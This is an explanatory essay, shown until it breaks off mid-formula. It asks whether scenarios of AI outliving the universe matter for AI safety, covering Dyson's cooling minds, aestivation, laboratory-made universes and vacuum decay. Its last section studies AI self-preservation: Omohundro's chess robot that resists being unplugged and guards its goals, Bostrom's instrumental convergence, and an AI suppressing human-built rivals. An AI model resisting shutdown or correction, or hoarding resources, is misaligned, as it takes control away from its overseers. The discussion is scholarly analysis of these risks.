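# Whether scenarios of AI outliving the universe are a useful concern for AI safety

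## What the scenarios are and what it would mean to be concerned about them

In a far-future survival scenario, an artificial intelligence (AI), or a civilisation run by one, outlasts the stars or the universe. Alexey Turchin, who writes on life extension and human extinction risks, has used such scenarios to ask how people should build AI. He asked whether a superintelligent AI would be immortal. He reasoned that if it could be, it would survive the end of the universe and compute without limit, so its main instrumental goal (one that serves a further goal) would be to find a way to survive that end. If it could not be immortal, it would have only a finite number of computations, and its goal would be to create as much value as possible before it died.

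The question is partly about what a very capable machine would do and partly about what its makers should ask of it. Turchin also raised it for a more modest reason. He had noticed people discussing AI assume that a superintelligence could do almost anything, such as turn galaxies into quasars almost at once, and surviving the end of the universe is a hard test of that assumption.

Superintelligence here means an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making an AI pursue the goals its designers intended, rather than goals that only looked similar during testing. Turchin's question, if it belongs to AI safety at all, is part of alignment because it is about which goals an AI should have.

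Arguments about the far future also use expected value. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 5,000 lives has an expected value of five lives. An enormous outcome can therefore count for a lot even when it is very unlikely, which is why expected value keeps coming up in discussions of the end of the universe.

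### From Asimov's computer to artificial cosmogenesis

Most of these scenarios involve trying to escape heat death, the state in which no usable energy differences remain, so no further work or computation is possible. The idea comes from the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of an isolated system (roughly, its disorder) tends to increase. Hermann von Helmholtz applied the law to the universe as a whole in 1854.

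Isaac Asimov's *The Last Question* (1956) is about the heat death of the universe. In 2061, two technicians bet five dollars on whether entropy can be reversed, and ask a giant computer called Multivac how to massively decrease the entropy of the universe. It prints "INSUFFICIENT DATA FOR MEANINGFUL ANSWER". Over the next ten trillion years, people ask ever more advanced computers the same question and get the same reply. Eventually the last human consciousness merges with the last computer, which sits in hyperspace and keeps working after the universe is dead. It finds the answer and, with nobody left to tell, demonstrates it with the words "LET THERE BE LIGHT!" The story contains most of what later writers discuss, except that its technicians worry about the Sun and nobody fears the computer.

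Half a century later, Clément Vidal, a philosopher at the Free University of Brussels, defended something like Asimov's ending in earnest. *The Future of Scientific Simulations* (Vidal, 2008) starts from the usual forecast that the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in about 6 billion years, the stars will use up their hydrogen, and even very massive black holes will evaporate in about 10⁹⁸ years. Moving to another star therefore only delays the problem.

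His way out has two stages. As computing power grows, he expects scientists eventually to simulate a whole universe, including its physical, biological and cultural evolution, and to rerun it under other laws and starting conditions. A civilisation that could do this might then use what it had learned to make a real universe. Vidal calls the combined discipline artificial cosmogenesis, by analogy with artificial life, whose researchers build lifelike systems in software, robots or chemicals. He takes the mechanism from the physicist Lee Smolin, who proposed that black holes produce new universes with slightly different physical constants. Smolin's theory treats these differences as random, but Vidal extends it so that intelligent beings favour some constants over others, much as a breeder favours some animals. Here, universe engineering means deliberately starting a new universe, or changing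 the fate or physical constants of one.

Vidal calls his approach speculative philosophy. He places the making of real universes in the far future, leaves open how much control anyone would have over the result, and sets the ethics aside. In his doctoral thesis, *The Beginning and the End* (2013), he traces the idea through three earlier writers. Allen Tough suggested in 1986 that an advanced civilisation might carry its knowledge and genes into another universe. Louis Crane conjectured in 1994 that successful industrial civilisations would eventually make black holes. Edward Harrison combined Smolin's theory in 1995 with the possibility of making a universe in a laboratory.

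Most of the people Vidal talks to think it is too early to worry about cosmic doom. He disagrees strongly, and asks when people should start worrying about the far future, if not now. An ordinary answer is that they should start when doing so would achieve something that waiting would not. Vidal's question doesn't include a deadline of that kind, but Turchin tries to give one.

### Turchin's case for urgency

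Turchin, in *How to Survive the End of the Universe*, gives three reasons why such a remote problem may matter now. First, people may soon have to settle the final goals of superintelligent AI and of space colonisation. On optimistic models, he writes, humanity could send out self-copying probes at close to the speed of light within a few hundred years, and these would be hard to reprogram once they had left in opposite directions. Second, a way to survive the end of the universe would make indefinite life extension look plausible, and he hopes this would encourage investment in life extension and in preventing global catastrophes. Third, he thinks people who understand how the universe could end are less likely to end it by accident. For example, he thinks there is a very small chance that a particle collider could set off false vacuum decay. If empty space is not in its lowest possible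 energy state, a bubble of lower-energy vacuum could form and spread at the speed of light, destroying every object in its path.

Only the reason about final goals has much to do with AI. The hope about life extension concerns morale. The collider worry is for physicists who plan experiments, and it would be just as pressing if heat death were inescapable. So the case for considering the end of the universe in AI safety depends on one claim, that somebody will soon set goals that nobody can later revise.

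Those goals would have to settle how to use the resources within reach. Turchin describes two policies: get most of the value out of the observable universe and accept its natural end, or spend most of the resources on a risky bet with a very high payoff, the search for a way to survive. (He himself compares the enterprise to Pascal's wager.) Expected value shows what is at issue. Let V be the value of accepting the end, and suppose that the bet uses up half the resources, and with them half of V. If the bet succeeds with probability p and then yields W, it beats acceptance when

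V/2 + pW > V, that is, when pW > V/2.

If p is one in a million, W has to be more than 500,000 times V. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows p. But the inequality shows that pursuing survival involves a tradeoff, because an AI with this goal would use matter and energy for escape that it could have used for whoever was alive at the time.

Turchin sorts the possible methods into seven families. They cover heat death and abrupt endings such as a Big Crunch, in which gravity overcomes the expansion and the universe collapses, and a Big Rip, in which the expansion reaches infinite speed in a finite time. The best-known proposal for the Big Crunch is the Omega Point of the physicist Frank Tipler, who suggested that a civilisation could use the energy of the collapse to carry out infinitely many computations before the final moment.

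| Family | One example |
|---|---|
| Use the energy of the catastrophe | Tipler's Omega Point |
| Go to a parallel world | Send a small package of data through a wormhole to another universe |
| Prevent the end | Move huge masses to change the density and curvature of the universe |
| Survive the end | Start a new universe from an artificial black hole and send terabytes of data about this civilisation into it |
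| Manipulate time | Send a tiny probe back to the early universe |
| Dissolve the problem | Discover that the universe is a simulation and persuade its operators to keep it running |
| Work at the meta-level | Build a superintelligent AI and give it the task of finding a way |

Physics may rule out many of the ideas in Turchin's table, which also differ greatly in kind. Under dissolving the problem, he includes proving that a benevolent God exists, and accepting and celebrating the end. Accepting the end is sensible advice, but it isn't really a method of survival. Turchin takes the number of ideas as a reason for cautious optimism. That seems too generous, because many of them could fail together. For example, if no information can pass from one universe to another, several rows of the table fail. Discussing Tipler's scheme, he also remarks that the best ideas in this field can become obsolete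 in just twenty years.

The plan uses AI in two ways. In the last row of the table, AI is the researcher who looks for the exit. Turchin also thinks that whoever defines the goals of a superintelligent singleton, meaning a single AI with no rival, should make outlasting the universe one of them. This goes much further than a research assignment that people can cancel, because a final goal is designed to stay in place. An AI with this goal would have a standing reason to gather and save resources for as long as it existed.

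Turchin also limits survivors to "human-originated intelligence which has at least some of our values". An AI that outlived the universe after dropping those values would not count as a survivor under this definition. The hopeful version of the scenario therefore assumes that someone has already solved alignment, at least in part.

### A different claim from extinction this century

Much of the worry in AI safety is about the much nearer risk that AI will kill everyone within years or a few decades. Both scenarios involve a superintelligence, so they are easy to confuse.

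The argument for the nearer danger doesn't depend on the end of the universe. One version is *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page argues that a superintelligence would want to share the universe with as few other superintelligences as possible, because it would then have more resources for any open-ended aim. The AI would therefore want to stop humans from building competitors. Since humans decide when a competitor gets built, even a young AI might have to act before it was ready. This danger comes from competition for resources and from rivals that somebody might build next year, so it would be the same even if nothing could delay heat death.

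Turchin treats AI safety and surviving the end of the universe separately in his own work. *5 ways to save humanity from a malicious ai* (proto.life, 2021) reported that he had begun a regularly updated letter to persuade a future AI to let humanity live. He expects the threat to come from a superintelligent but "adolescent" system, and his arguments range from the benefits of cooperation to doubts about whether the AI's world is real. In his paper on the end of the universe, he makes the only clear connection between the two subjects, which he calls "rather trivial but worth mentioning": if humanity and its descendants die out first, nobody will need an escape plan.

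So evidence for one claim is not, by itself, evidence for the other. If physicists showed that a laboratory could start a new universe, survival scenarios would become more credible, but the odds of extinction by 2100 would not change. If a test caught an AI system sabotaging its own shutdown, the result would be relevant to extinction and might suggest that such systems would try to last, but it would not show whether anything could escape the universe. Both claims do assume that people will build a superintelligence, so evidence about that premise should affect the credibility of both. Even so, a good argument about the coming decades is not enough to make a claim about the next 10¹⁰⁰ years credible.

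An AI's efforts to survive heat death also shouldn't reassure anyone about the nearer danger. Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. An AI could work with great ingenuity to outlast the stars, an aim many people share, in order to pursue a final goal that gives no weight to people.

### What the concern would be for

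Whether these scenarios are a useful concern depends on what the concern is meant to accomplish. A claim has decision relevance when believing or rejecting it would change what someone should do now. A scenario can have decision relevance for someone who writes an AI's goals but not for someone who awards grants.

Turchin suggests something close to funding this work now when he writes that preventing the end of the universe could be a priority for effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Supporters of funding it now would have to show that a researcher hired today can achieve something that a later one could not. Turchin's own timetable makes that difficult for heat death. He would address false vacuum decay first, and he places a Big Rip at least 20 billion years away. By his figures, heat death would stop all processes somewhere between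 10¹⁰⁰ and 10²⁰⁰ years from now, and he writes that "we have plenty of time to prepare for it". He also thinks that nobody can choose a method before learning how the universe will end, which might take a superintelligent AI a few millennia or might take billions of years of observation. On either estimate, a grant made today for escaping heat death would achieve very little.

A more modest proposal, which needs hardly any funding, is for designers to consider the scenarios when fixing an AI's goals and to notice when the wording favors one response to them. "Create as much value as you can" might lead an AI to use up everything within reach before the universe ends, or to hoard everything for an escape, depending on what it came to believe about physics, and its designers might not have intended either. This matters to designers only if they can specify goals that precisely and nobody will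 be able to change the goals afterwards. If people can still revise them, the question can wait until more is known about cosmology.

The scenarios can also serve as a thought experiment, even if they are unlikely or physically impossible. On some views, an AI with endless time ahead of it has infinite value to gain. Multiplying infinite value by any probability above zero gives infinity, so a plan to escape heat death with a one-in-a-trillion chance of working has the same expected value as a plan that is nearly certain to work. Both rank above every finite good, including the survival of everyone now alive. The mistake lies either in ranking plans by expected value or in treating the value of endless time as infinite, and finding out which is worthwhile even for someone who is quite sure that heat death will stop every machine.

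## What physics allows: outlasting the universe or starting another

An AI that tried to outlast the stars would have two broad options. It could stay in this universe and run on less and less energy, or it could start a new universe and try to send some part of itself there. Physicists have studied both for decades, mostly without AI in mind. They write about "life" or "civilisations", but they model a mind as a physical system that processes information and gives off heat, so their results apply to a machine at least as well as to a person.

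### How finite energy could last forever

In *Time without end*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) asked whether life could go on forever in a universe that never stops expanding. His answer depends on whether consciousness needs particular materials. If it needs flesh and blood, for example, then life needs warmth and liquid water and will die when the fuel for them runs out. Dyson assumed instead that consciousness depends on structure, so a mind could move into a body suited to a colder universe, such as a sentient computer or a huge cloud of charged dust grains.

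Dyson also proposed a biological scaling hypothesis. If a creature were copied with all its energies halved, and the copy lived at half the absolute temperature, it would be alive and have the same subjective experience as the original, but it would do everything at half the speed. Dyson found this plausible because energy sets the pace of change in quantum mechanics, though he admitted that no experiment could yet test it.

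The hypothesis leads to two formulas. Let T be the creature's temperature in kelvins (K), which count up from absolute zero. The amount of time it experiences, which Dyson called subjective time, is

u = f ∫ T dt,

where f is a constant that gives a person at 300 K about one moment of experience per second. The power it uses is

P = k f Q T²,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and Q is the entropy that the creature produces in each moment. Dyson used Q as a measure of complexity and put it at about 10²³ bits for a human being.

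A mind at half the temperature thinks half as fast but uses a quarter of the power, so each thought takes half as much energy. If the mind kept cooling, it could have an endless series of thoughts, each using less energy than the last. The total energy used could still be finite, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 2.

Waste heat limits how cold the mind can get. As the temperature drops, the power that a body can radiate into space falls as T³, while the heat the mind produces falls only as T². Below a certain temperature, the mind would produce heat faster than it could lose it. Dyson put this limit at 10⁻¹² K multiplied by Q/N, where N is the number of electrons in the radiator. Nobody can collect an unlimited number of electrons, so the mind can't keep cooling, and it has to keep using some minimum power until the fuel is gone.

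Dyson's way around this was hibernation. The mind switches itself on for only a fraction g of the time, but its radiator works all the time. Subjective time and total energy then become

u = f ∫ g T dt and E = k f Q ∫ g T² dt.

Now let both g and T fall with the age of the universe as t^(−α), where α says how fast the mind cools. This gives

u ∝ ∫ t^(−2α) dt and E ∝ ∫ t^(−3α) dt.

The integral of 1/tⁿ out to infinite time is finite only when n is greater than 1. Subjective time is therefore unlimited if α is at most 1/2, and total energy use is finite if α is more than 1/3. Any α between 1/3 and 1/2 satisfies both conditions. The mind also has to stay warmer than the sky to shed its heat, which is possible in the ever-expanding universe that Dyson considered because the sky cools faster than the mind does.

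In a worked example, he set α = 3/8. A society as complex as present humanity would then need about 6 × 10³⁰ joules to live forever, which the Sun puts out in a few hours. Its subjective time would grow as the fourth root of the universe's age, so to experience ten times as much, it would have to wait until the universe was 10,000 times as old.

Another difficulty is that a digital memory built from a finite number of atoms has a finite capacity. Dyson thought immortality hardly worthwhile if it meant erasing one's origins to make room for new experience. He suggested storing information in a quantity such as the angle between two stars, which an observer could measure to more and more digits as the stars moved apart. The capacity of such a memory would grow without limit, but only as the logarithm of time.

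### Why a lowest temperature ends the plan

Dyson assumed a universe whose expansion slows over time, but in 1998 astronomers reported that the expansion appears to be speeding up. Cosmologists use the name "dark energy" for whatever causes this acceleration. Its simplest form is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that doesn't thin out as space expands. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), worked out how a cosmological constant would affect Dyson's plan.

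It would put a horizon around every observer, about 18 billion light years away, and nothing beyond that horizon could ever send the observer a signal. Such a horizon gives off very faint radiation at a constant temperature, much as a black hole's horizon does. A radiator can't cool below that temperature without a refrigerator, which uses energy. The mind therefore has a lowest working temperature, T_min, however long it waits.

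This is enough to defeat hibernation. Since T never falls below T_min, Dyson's formula for energy gives

E = k f Q ∫ g T² dt ≥ k Q T_min u, so u ≤ E / (k Q T_min).

This limit doesn't depend on the fraction g, so sleeping can spread the moments over a longer period but can't add any beyond the limit. A finite supply of energy supports only a finite number of moments, and the supply is finite because the expansion of the universe carries everything outside the local supercluster of galaxies out of reach. The mind couldn't get its energy from the horizon's radiation either, because cooling a body enough for the radiation to warm it takes more usable energy than the warming gives back.

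Krauss and Starkman went on to argue that Dyson's plan fails in any universe that expands forever. Hibernating life needs an alarm clock to wake it, and any alarm clock made from a finite number of particles will eventually break while no one is awake to repair it. They also argued that a finite system has only a finite number of states, so it could compute forever only by reprocessing the same data, which may not count as living.

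This wider argument is less secure than the one about temperature. According to *The Beginning and the End*, Dyson replied that the limit on states applies only to digital computers, not analogue ones. Freese and Kinney, in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* (2002), objected that if the horizon keeps growing, states of ever lower energy become available. They called this reply speculative and weren't sure that such a system would still count as finite. The alarm clock problem is harder to dismiss. A sleeper could wake every time only if the chance of a breakdown shrank quickly enough from one sleep to the next, even though the sleeps keep getting longer.

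Even pessimists such as Krauss and Starkman put the physical limit on a civilisation's life at more than 10⁵⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ years, and they suggested that this limit might be of more philosophical than practical interest. Other things, such as the decay of matter, could end a civilisation sooner.

### What a colder universe would buy

The same lowest temperature also limits ordinary computation. Landauer's limit is the least energy that a computer must give off as heat to erase one bit of information at temperature T:

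E = k T ln 2.

A computer can in principle avoid this energy use by working reversibly, so that it never erases information. But it will make errors, and correcting them eventually requires erasing information.

The sky today has a temperature of about 3 K. At that temperature the limit is

(1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 3 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules per bit.

With a cosmological constant, the sky's temperature would eventually settle at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, and erasing a bit would take at least about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules. One joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²² bits now, and could erase about 3.9 × 10⁵² then. This gain of about 10³⁰ times is finite because the temperature stops falling.

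Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, used this gain to explain why nobody has seen any aliens. Old civilisations may have gathered their resources and now be aestivating (sleeping through a hot season) until the universe has cooled, in about 1.4 trillion years. By the paper's estimate, the mass of the Earth alone, converted to energy and used at the end of that wait, would power more computation than burning the whole observable universe today.

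A sleeping civilisation could leave the stars burning in plain view and lose little, because a star turns less than a thousandth of its mass into light over its lifetime. It would have more reason to stop gas from escaping galaxies or falling into black holes, so the hypothesis predicts that astronomers should see less of this waste than expected.

Sandberg and colleagues also calculated what a civilisation could do with a supercluster of galaxies. It could carry out about 10⁹³ erasures over more than 10⁴⁴ years if it ran at 10⁻⁸ K and used about as much power as a large power plant produces today. If it ran close to the lowest temperature, it could carry out about 10¹¹⁵, but it would have to wait 10¹⁷ years after each erasure for the heat to leave.

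Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) replied in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that almost none of this is a reason to wait. The energy needed to erase a bit in Landauer's formula depends on temperature because the formula assumes that the computer dumps its disorder into surroundings at that temperature. The resource a computer fundamentally uses up is negentropy, the amount by which a system falls short of the greatest disorder it could have. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of information at any temperature.

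They showed how this works with a hot object and a cold one. Heat flowing from one to the other drives an engine, and the engine clears the computer's memory by moving the disorder into the colder object. This can go on until the two objects reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can clear is

(S_max − S) / ln 2,

where S is the entropy of the two objects at the start and S_max is their entropy when they have reached the same temperature. The temperature of the sky doesn't appear anywhere in this formula. The universe is still full of hot and cold things, so a civilisation can compute now without giving up anything later, provided that it doesn't let the heat leak into the sky.

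Waiting becomes worthwhile only once the civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up the usable energy within it. It can then still draw on the temperature difference between that lukewarm matter and the cooling sky. Doing so continuously would yield almost nothing, because the work from each small drop in temperature is proportional to the square of the drop. If the civilisation instead waited for the lowest temperature and used the difference all at once, the number of bits it could erase would be inversely proportional to that temperature. The factor of 10³⁰ therefore applies to this leftover heat, not to the fuel available today.

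The reply by Bennett and colleagues seems right about the thermodynamics, and Sandberg confirmed to them that they had summarised his argument fairly. They warn that their model leaves out much of a real expanding universe, such as how slowly matter exchanges heat with an almost empty sky. Their result also undermines the comforting idea that a long-lived AI would sit quietly for a trillion years. According to Bennett and colleagues, the cooling of the sky gives a civilisation an extra incentive to control as much matter as possible, because even matter that is useless as fuel can be used to wall off part of the radiation. Neither side's argument makes infinite computation possible.

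### How quickly the forecast changes

All these limits depend on how the universe will expand, and the forecast has changed more than once since Dyson wrote in 1979. Nobody knew then whether the universe would expand forever or collapse. He calculated that life in a simple collapsing universe would need infinite energy to experience even a finite amount of time. He then wondered whether intelligent beings could break such a universe open so that part of it kept expanding, which is an early example of universe engineering.

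Tipler took the opposite view of collapse. His Omega Point scenario needs the universe to collapse, because the collapse would supply unlimited energy and computation. *The Beginning and the End* points out that the scenario fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. This would rule it out even if Tipler's mathematics is correct.

Dyson's plan could become possible again in the same way. Freese and Kinney studied what happens if dark energy is not a cosmological constant. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. For a cosmological constant, w is exactly −1. If w stays fixed at any value between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates, but the horizon keeps growing and its temperature falls as 1/t. That is faster than the mind has to cool in Dyson's plan, so his range of cooling rates works again if his other assumptions hold.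 Freese and Kinney also considered quintessence, a field that fills space and slowly changes its energy, and found that only some forms of it leave room for endless life.

Life ends if w stays at exactly −1 forever, but may go on if w stays only slightly higher, at −0.999. Astronomers could show that w differs from −1, but no measurement is precise enough to show that it is exactly −1, so observation alone could never prove that a cosmological constant rules out Dyson's route.

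There is now some evidence that dark energy changes over time. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) survey maps millions of galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. In March 2025 its scientists reported that their map, combined with other observations, fits a changing dark energy better than a constant one. The preference was between 2.8 and 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which catalogue of exploding stars they added. Physicists usually want five before they claim a discovery.

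If the finding holds up, the main reason to expect a permanent lowest temperature will be gone. That wouldn't show that Dyson was right, because his plan depends on how the universe will expand for the rest of time, and galaxy surveys record only its past expansion. Dark energy that is weakening now could fade away, settle at a new constant value, or turn negative and make the universe collapse. Many incompatible models remain open, and most of them are dead ends for life, according to *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009). The next survey could rule out any one of these models, which is a reason for caution about any plan that relies on one.

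### Making a universe in a laboratory

The one possibility Krauss and Starkman left open was that strong gravity might allow a civilisation to create a new universe and move information into it, though they called this "vastly more speculative" than anything else they discussed.

The idea comes from inflation, a brief burst of extremely fast expansion that most cosmologists think took place in the early universe. Such a burst can be driven by a false vacuum, which is space in a high-energy state rather than its lowest possible one. If someone could make a bubble of false vacuum larger than its own horizon, it would inflate on its own. From outside, it would look like a small black hole. All its growth would take place in new space on the other side, so it wouldn't expand into the laboratory.

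Starting another universe might take surprisingly little matter. In *Hard Art of the Universe Creation* (1991), Linde estimated that one version of inflation would need about a hundred kilograms and another only a few hundred-thousandths of a gram. The amount falls as the energy density rises, because a denser bubble has a smaller horizon and the volume it has to fill shrinks faster than the density grows. But the density would be far beyond anything people can produce.

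Edward Farhi and Alan Guth found a deeper problem in *An Obstacle to Creating a Universe in the Laboratory* (1987). They proved that any spherical bubble of false vacuum that grows beyond a critical size must have come from an initial singularity, a point where the known laws of physics break down. Their proof relies on the fact that space in an inflating region grows so fast that even light aimed inwards spreads out. A theorem by Roger Penrose shows that at least one ray of such light, traced backwards, must end abruptly, as long as no light ray ever meets negative energy. Nobody has an initial singularity to start from, and a bubble made without one is too small to inflate.

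The proof relies on two assumptions that an engineer might be able to get around. The first is that the bubble is a perfect sphere, and Farhi and Guth didn't know whether a lopsided one could avoid the problem. The second is a condition on energy that holds for almost all theories of matter, but only in classical physics, which leaves out quantum effects.

In *Is it possible to create a universe in the laboratory by quantum tunneling?* (1990), Farhi, Guth and Jemal Guven studied whether a universe could be made through quantum tunnelling, in which a system passes through a barrier that it doesn't have the energy to climb. They began with a small bubble that needs no singularity. Under classical physics, it would grow to a maximum size and collapse. They calculated the chance that it would instead tunnel into a larger bubble of the same mass and go on to inflate. One of their two methods was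 flawed. Another group's results agreed with theirs, but Linde doubted the set-up both groups used. Both assumed a bubble with a very thin wall, which doesn't fit the standard versions of inflation. The only known way to make the small bubble was to heat a region of space, and in realistic models the heat would contain far more energy than the false vacuum.

It may also be wrong to say that the experimenter made the new universe. *Eternal Inflation, past and future* (2007) describes the tunnelling as "acausal", because the small bubble jumps across a black-hole horizon to become a large bubble on the far side. As the bubble's mass goes to zero, the original space seems to play no part in the event.

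A small bubble of false vacuum collapses almost at once, which leaves hardly any time for tunnelling. *The universe out of a monopole in the laboratory?* (Sakai, Nakao and colleagues, 2006) starts instead with a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle that has a north or a south magnetic pole but not both. In some theories, the core of a monopole contains false vacuum and the particle can be stable.

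Whether their monopole inflates depends mainly on its mass. In one set of calculations, a monopole with a mass of 0.58 in the model's units pulsated without ever inflating, and one with a mass of 0.64 inflated. An experimenter might therefore make a stable monopole inflate by adding mass to it. Sakai and colleagues imagined doing this by surrounding the monopole with a spherical domain wall, a thin sheet of energy that would shrink and hit it. A monopole with a mass of 0.61 was stable but could tunnel into an inflating state.

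The new universe still has a singularity in its past, so this doesn't refute Farhi and Guth. But that singularity lies in the experimenter's future, inside the black hole that forms, so the experimenter wouldn't need one to start with. This is an advance on the earlier proposals, at least in theory.

The remaining problems are large. Nobody has ever detected a magnetic monopole. The classical solution passes through an inner horizon that may be unstable, and Sakai and colleagues admitted its physical meaning was still unclear. Tunnelling is likely only near the Planck scale, the energy at which gravity and quantum mechanics both matter. That is about a million billion times the energy of the largest particle collider. *How to create a universe* describes the monopole proposal as beyond current technology but theoretically possible. "Theoretically possible" here means no known law clearly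 forbids it, a much weaker claim than that a superintelligence could do it.

### What could get across

An AI that started a new universe would have trouble finding out that it had. In the monopole model, the experimenter can't see the result without entering the black hole, which eventually evaporates. *Creation and Structure of Baby Universes in Monopole Collisions*, which studies what happens when several monopoles merge, also concludes that no signal from inside can reach the experimenter. In one possible outcome, the new region pinches off completely, leaving no connection between the two universes.

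Linde made the point that matters most for survival, which is that the maker of a new universe could neither enter it nor send an ordinary message into it. The maker could not enter because the new universe starts out microscopic and extremely dense, and by the time it is large enough to live in, it has separated from the old one. A message would fail because an inflating region expands by its own laws, whatever happens outside, and the expansion smooths away the details of how it began. Any mark the maker left at the start would stretch until it was far too large for an inhabitant to see.

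This counts heavily against one of the proposals in Turchin's table, to start a universe from an artificial black hole and send terabytes of data into it. The maker might still influence the new universe's physical constants, as Vidal hoped. Those constants might make stars and chemistry possible, but they carry too little information to describe a person, a language or a set of goals.

It is therefore doubtful that making a universe counts as surviving. A mind that copied itself into a new universe would not move there itself, but it would at least leave something there with its memories. A maker that could only choose the constants would not leave even a copy, and it would still be in the old universe when the usable energy ran out. Turchin's definition requires a survivor to be a human-originated intelligence with some human values. Whatever evolved in the new universe would have no human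 origin except that the maker had started its universe, and it would have human values only by luck.

Starting another universe is most like having a child whom one can never meet, name or teach. Somebody might want that very much, and whether it would be good is a moral question about the value of new universes. But it's a different aim from outlasting this universe. An AI that aimed to survive would have little reason to spend its last resources on starting another, though an AI that aimed to create value might have a strong reason to do so.

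Creating a universe deliberately might not add much. *Creation and Structure of Baby Universes in Monopole Collisions* raises the possibility that ordinary stars produce baby universes when they collapse into black holes. If they do, new universes are already appearing in great numbers, and an AI would contribute only by choosing the new universe's physical constants, if it could.

### Ending the universe early

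The physics of bubbles also poses a risk, because the space around us might itself be a false vacuum, or "metastable". If so, the false vacuum decay that worried Turchin could make every plan for the age of heat death pointless.

Experts disagree widely about the premise that our vacuum is metastable. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025) reports a survey of 20 experts, who on average gave it a 45% chance of being true. Individual answers ranged from practically 0% to 95%, so the average mainly reflects uncertainty. The respondents thought that settling the question would take a theory beyond the standard model of particle physics.

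*Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?* argues that the universe could end surprisingly soon. If the universe lasted forever, random fluctuations of the vacuum would occasionally produce a brief observation, and over infinite time there would be infinitely many. On the view that this is unacceptable, the paper concludes that the vacuum must decay quickly enough to prevent it, with a present chance of decay of at least about one in 96 billion per year. Decay at that rate would probably end the universe long before the sky reached its lowest temperature. But the argument depends on a view about which observers a theory should allow, and nobody has measured a decay rate.

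In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom asked how often such disasters could happen. They pointed out that the Earth's long survival is little evidence that the disasters are rare, because no observers exist in places where one has already happened. They used the date of the Earth's formation instead. If catastrophes were frequent, few regions would last long enough to form planets late, and most observers would live on planets that had formed early. The Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, which isn't early. They concluded that the average wait for a natural catastrophe of this kind is at least a little over a billion years, which would make the chance in any one century less than about one in ten million.

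*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* claims that this reasoning contains a fundamental error. If catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate, and observers evolve at a rate that doesn't depend on when their planet formed, then early and late planets have the same chance of surviving long enough to produce observers. The Earth's date of formation therefore gives no information about how often catastrophes happen. The bound would follow only if the catastrophes also stopped planets from forming. This is a good objection to applying the bound to every kind of disaster, including hostile robots that attack existing planets. It is much weaker for vacuum decay, because a bubble leaves nothing behind it from which a planet could form.

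For artificial vacuum decay, the bound helps only when the process that might trigger it also occurs in nature. Cosmic rays strike planets and stars with more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions often set off vacuum decay, the natural rate would exceed the bound. A collider that repeats what cosmic rays already do should therefore not set off vacuum decay.

More than half of the experts in the 2025 survey thought that no technology could trigger vacuum decay, even if the vacuum is metastable. A minority thought that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do it, but they generally expected it to be very hard even with the resources of a galaxy. The proposals for making a universe need energy densities far above those of any known cosmic-ray collision, so the Earth's survival so far is almost no evidence about whether trying them would be safe.

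## Whether an AI would want to outlast the universe, and what that says about AI today

Even if physics left a way out of the universe, an AI would look for it only if it had a reason to. The usual argument is that an agent has a better chance of achieving almost any goal if it still exists, so a capable AI will try to keep existing. If its goal has no end date, it will always have this reason to survive, so it would try to outlast the universe whatever the goal was. If this is right, Turchin's proposal that designers should make survival one of an AI's goals is unnecessary, because most AIs would try to survive anyway.

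The claim about continued existence is fairly strong, though philosophers dispute how strong. The inference from a long life to an endless one is much weaker.

### Why a chess robot would avoid shutdown

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", or tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Such systems would protect themselves, acquire resources and keep others from modifying their goals. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) illustrates this with a robot that wants only to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stay plugged in. This undercuts the common reassurance that someone can always unplug a robot. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives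 in One Sentence*, wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble following this, while adults at his lectures had stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

Bostrom generalised the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a few intermediate aims would help with a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes survival, keeping one's goals, clearer thinking, better technology and more resources. He thought "drive" was a misleading word because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns without any urge to do so, because not filing would get in the way of other things they want. An AI could keep itself running for a similar reason, without fearing death or valuing its own life.

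He added that an agent has this reason to survive only if its goal "extends some way into the future". He also thought that keeping the goal matters more than keeping the body for software, which can copy itself or move to another machine. An AI that wanted to calculate the digits of pi would lose nothing if a successor with the same goal took over. It would want the calculation to continue past the end of the universe, and its own survival would matter only as a means to that. Some goals don't even require a successor, because an AI could start something that needed no further attention, much as a salmon spawns and then dies.

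### How often survival is the best choice

Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives the example of becoming a billionaire. It would help with most people's aims, but most people sensibly don't try because it would take a lot of time and they would probably fail. Surviving for 10¹⁰⁰ years might be similar for an AI.

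To find out what intelligence alone would lead an agent to do, Gallow imagined a superintelligence called Sia whose desires come from a random draw. Every way the world could turn out, W, gets a number D(W) for how well it satisfies Sia. The expected value of an act A is then

EU(A) = Σ D(W) × P_A(W),

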